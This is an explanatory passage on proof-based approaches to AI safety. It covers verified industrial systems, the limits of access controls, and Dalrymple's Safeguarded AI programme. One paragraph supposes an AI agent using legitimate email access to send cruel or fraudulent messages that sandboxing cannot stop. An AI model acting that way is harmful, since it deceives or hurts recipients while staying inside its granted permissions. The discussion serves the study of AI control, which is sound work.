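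The industrial cases support parts of both positions. Engineers obtained strong guarantees about physical systems by choosing what to promise. GEC-Alsthom's engineers, for example, specified the order to brake and left the train's actual speed to others. But they knew how brakes worked, and Line 14's engineers had a track that rarely changed. Most of the faults that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems occurred where the proved program interacted with a network or a disk, which are far easier to model than a patient or a market. The approved list for the DNA machine also shifts the difficulty to the people who must decide what belongs on it.

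Access limits also don't prevent harm that a system can do with its legitimate access. An AI agent in an isolated virtual machine can't access another customer's memory, and Cedar can stop it from opening files it has no permission to read. But if its job includes sending email, neither isolation nor Cedar prevents it from sending a cruel or fraudulent message. Whether a message is fraudulent depends on what the recipient will believe, and nobody has a model of that precise enough for a proof.

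#### Progress since 2024

The three parts of the proposal have advanced at different speeds. The verifier has advanced most, because agents now write many of the proofs that people once had to write by hand. Safety specifications exist for limits on what happens inside a computer. One commercial example is the Nitro Isolation Engine, which places a proved limit on programs whose purpose the engine's makers don't know. World models of anything that involves people remain the weakest part.

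Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. The programme aimed to try the approach on systems such as electricity grids. Grids are a sensible choice judged by the features of the industrial cases, because engineers already have good models of them, the limits are numbers, and operators have the authority to set those limits. In January 2026 he told the Guardian that the science needed to ensure advanced AI systems are reliable would probably not arrive in time, given the economic pressure, and that the next best thing was to control and reduce the harm they do.
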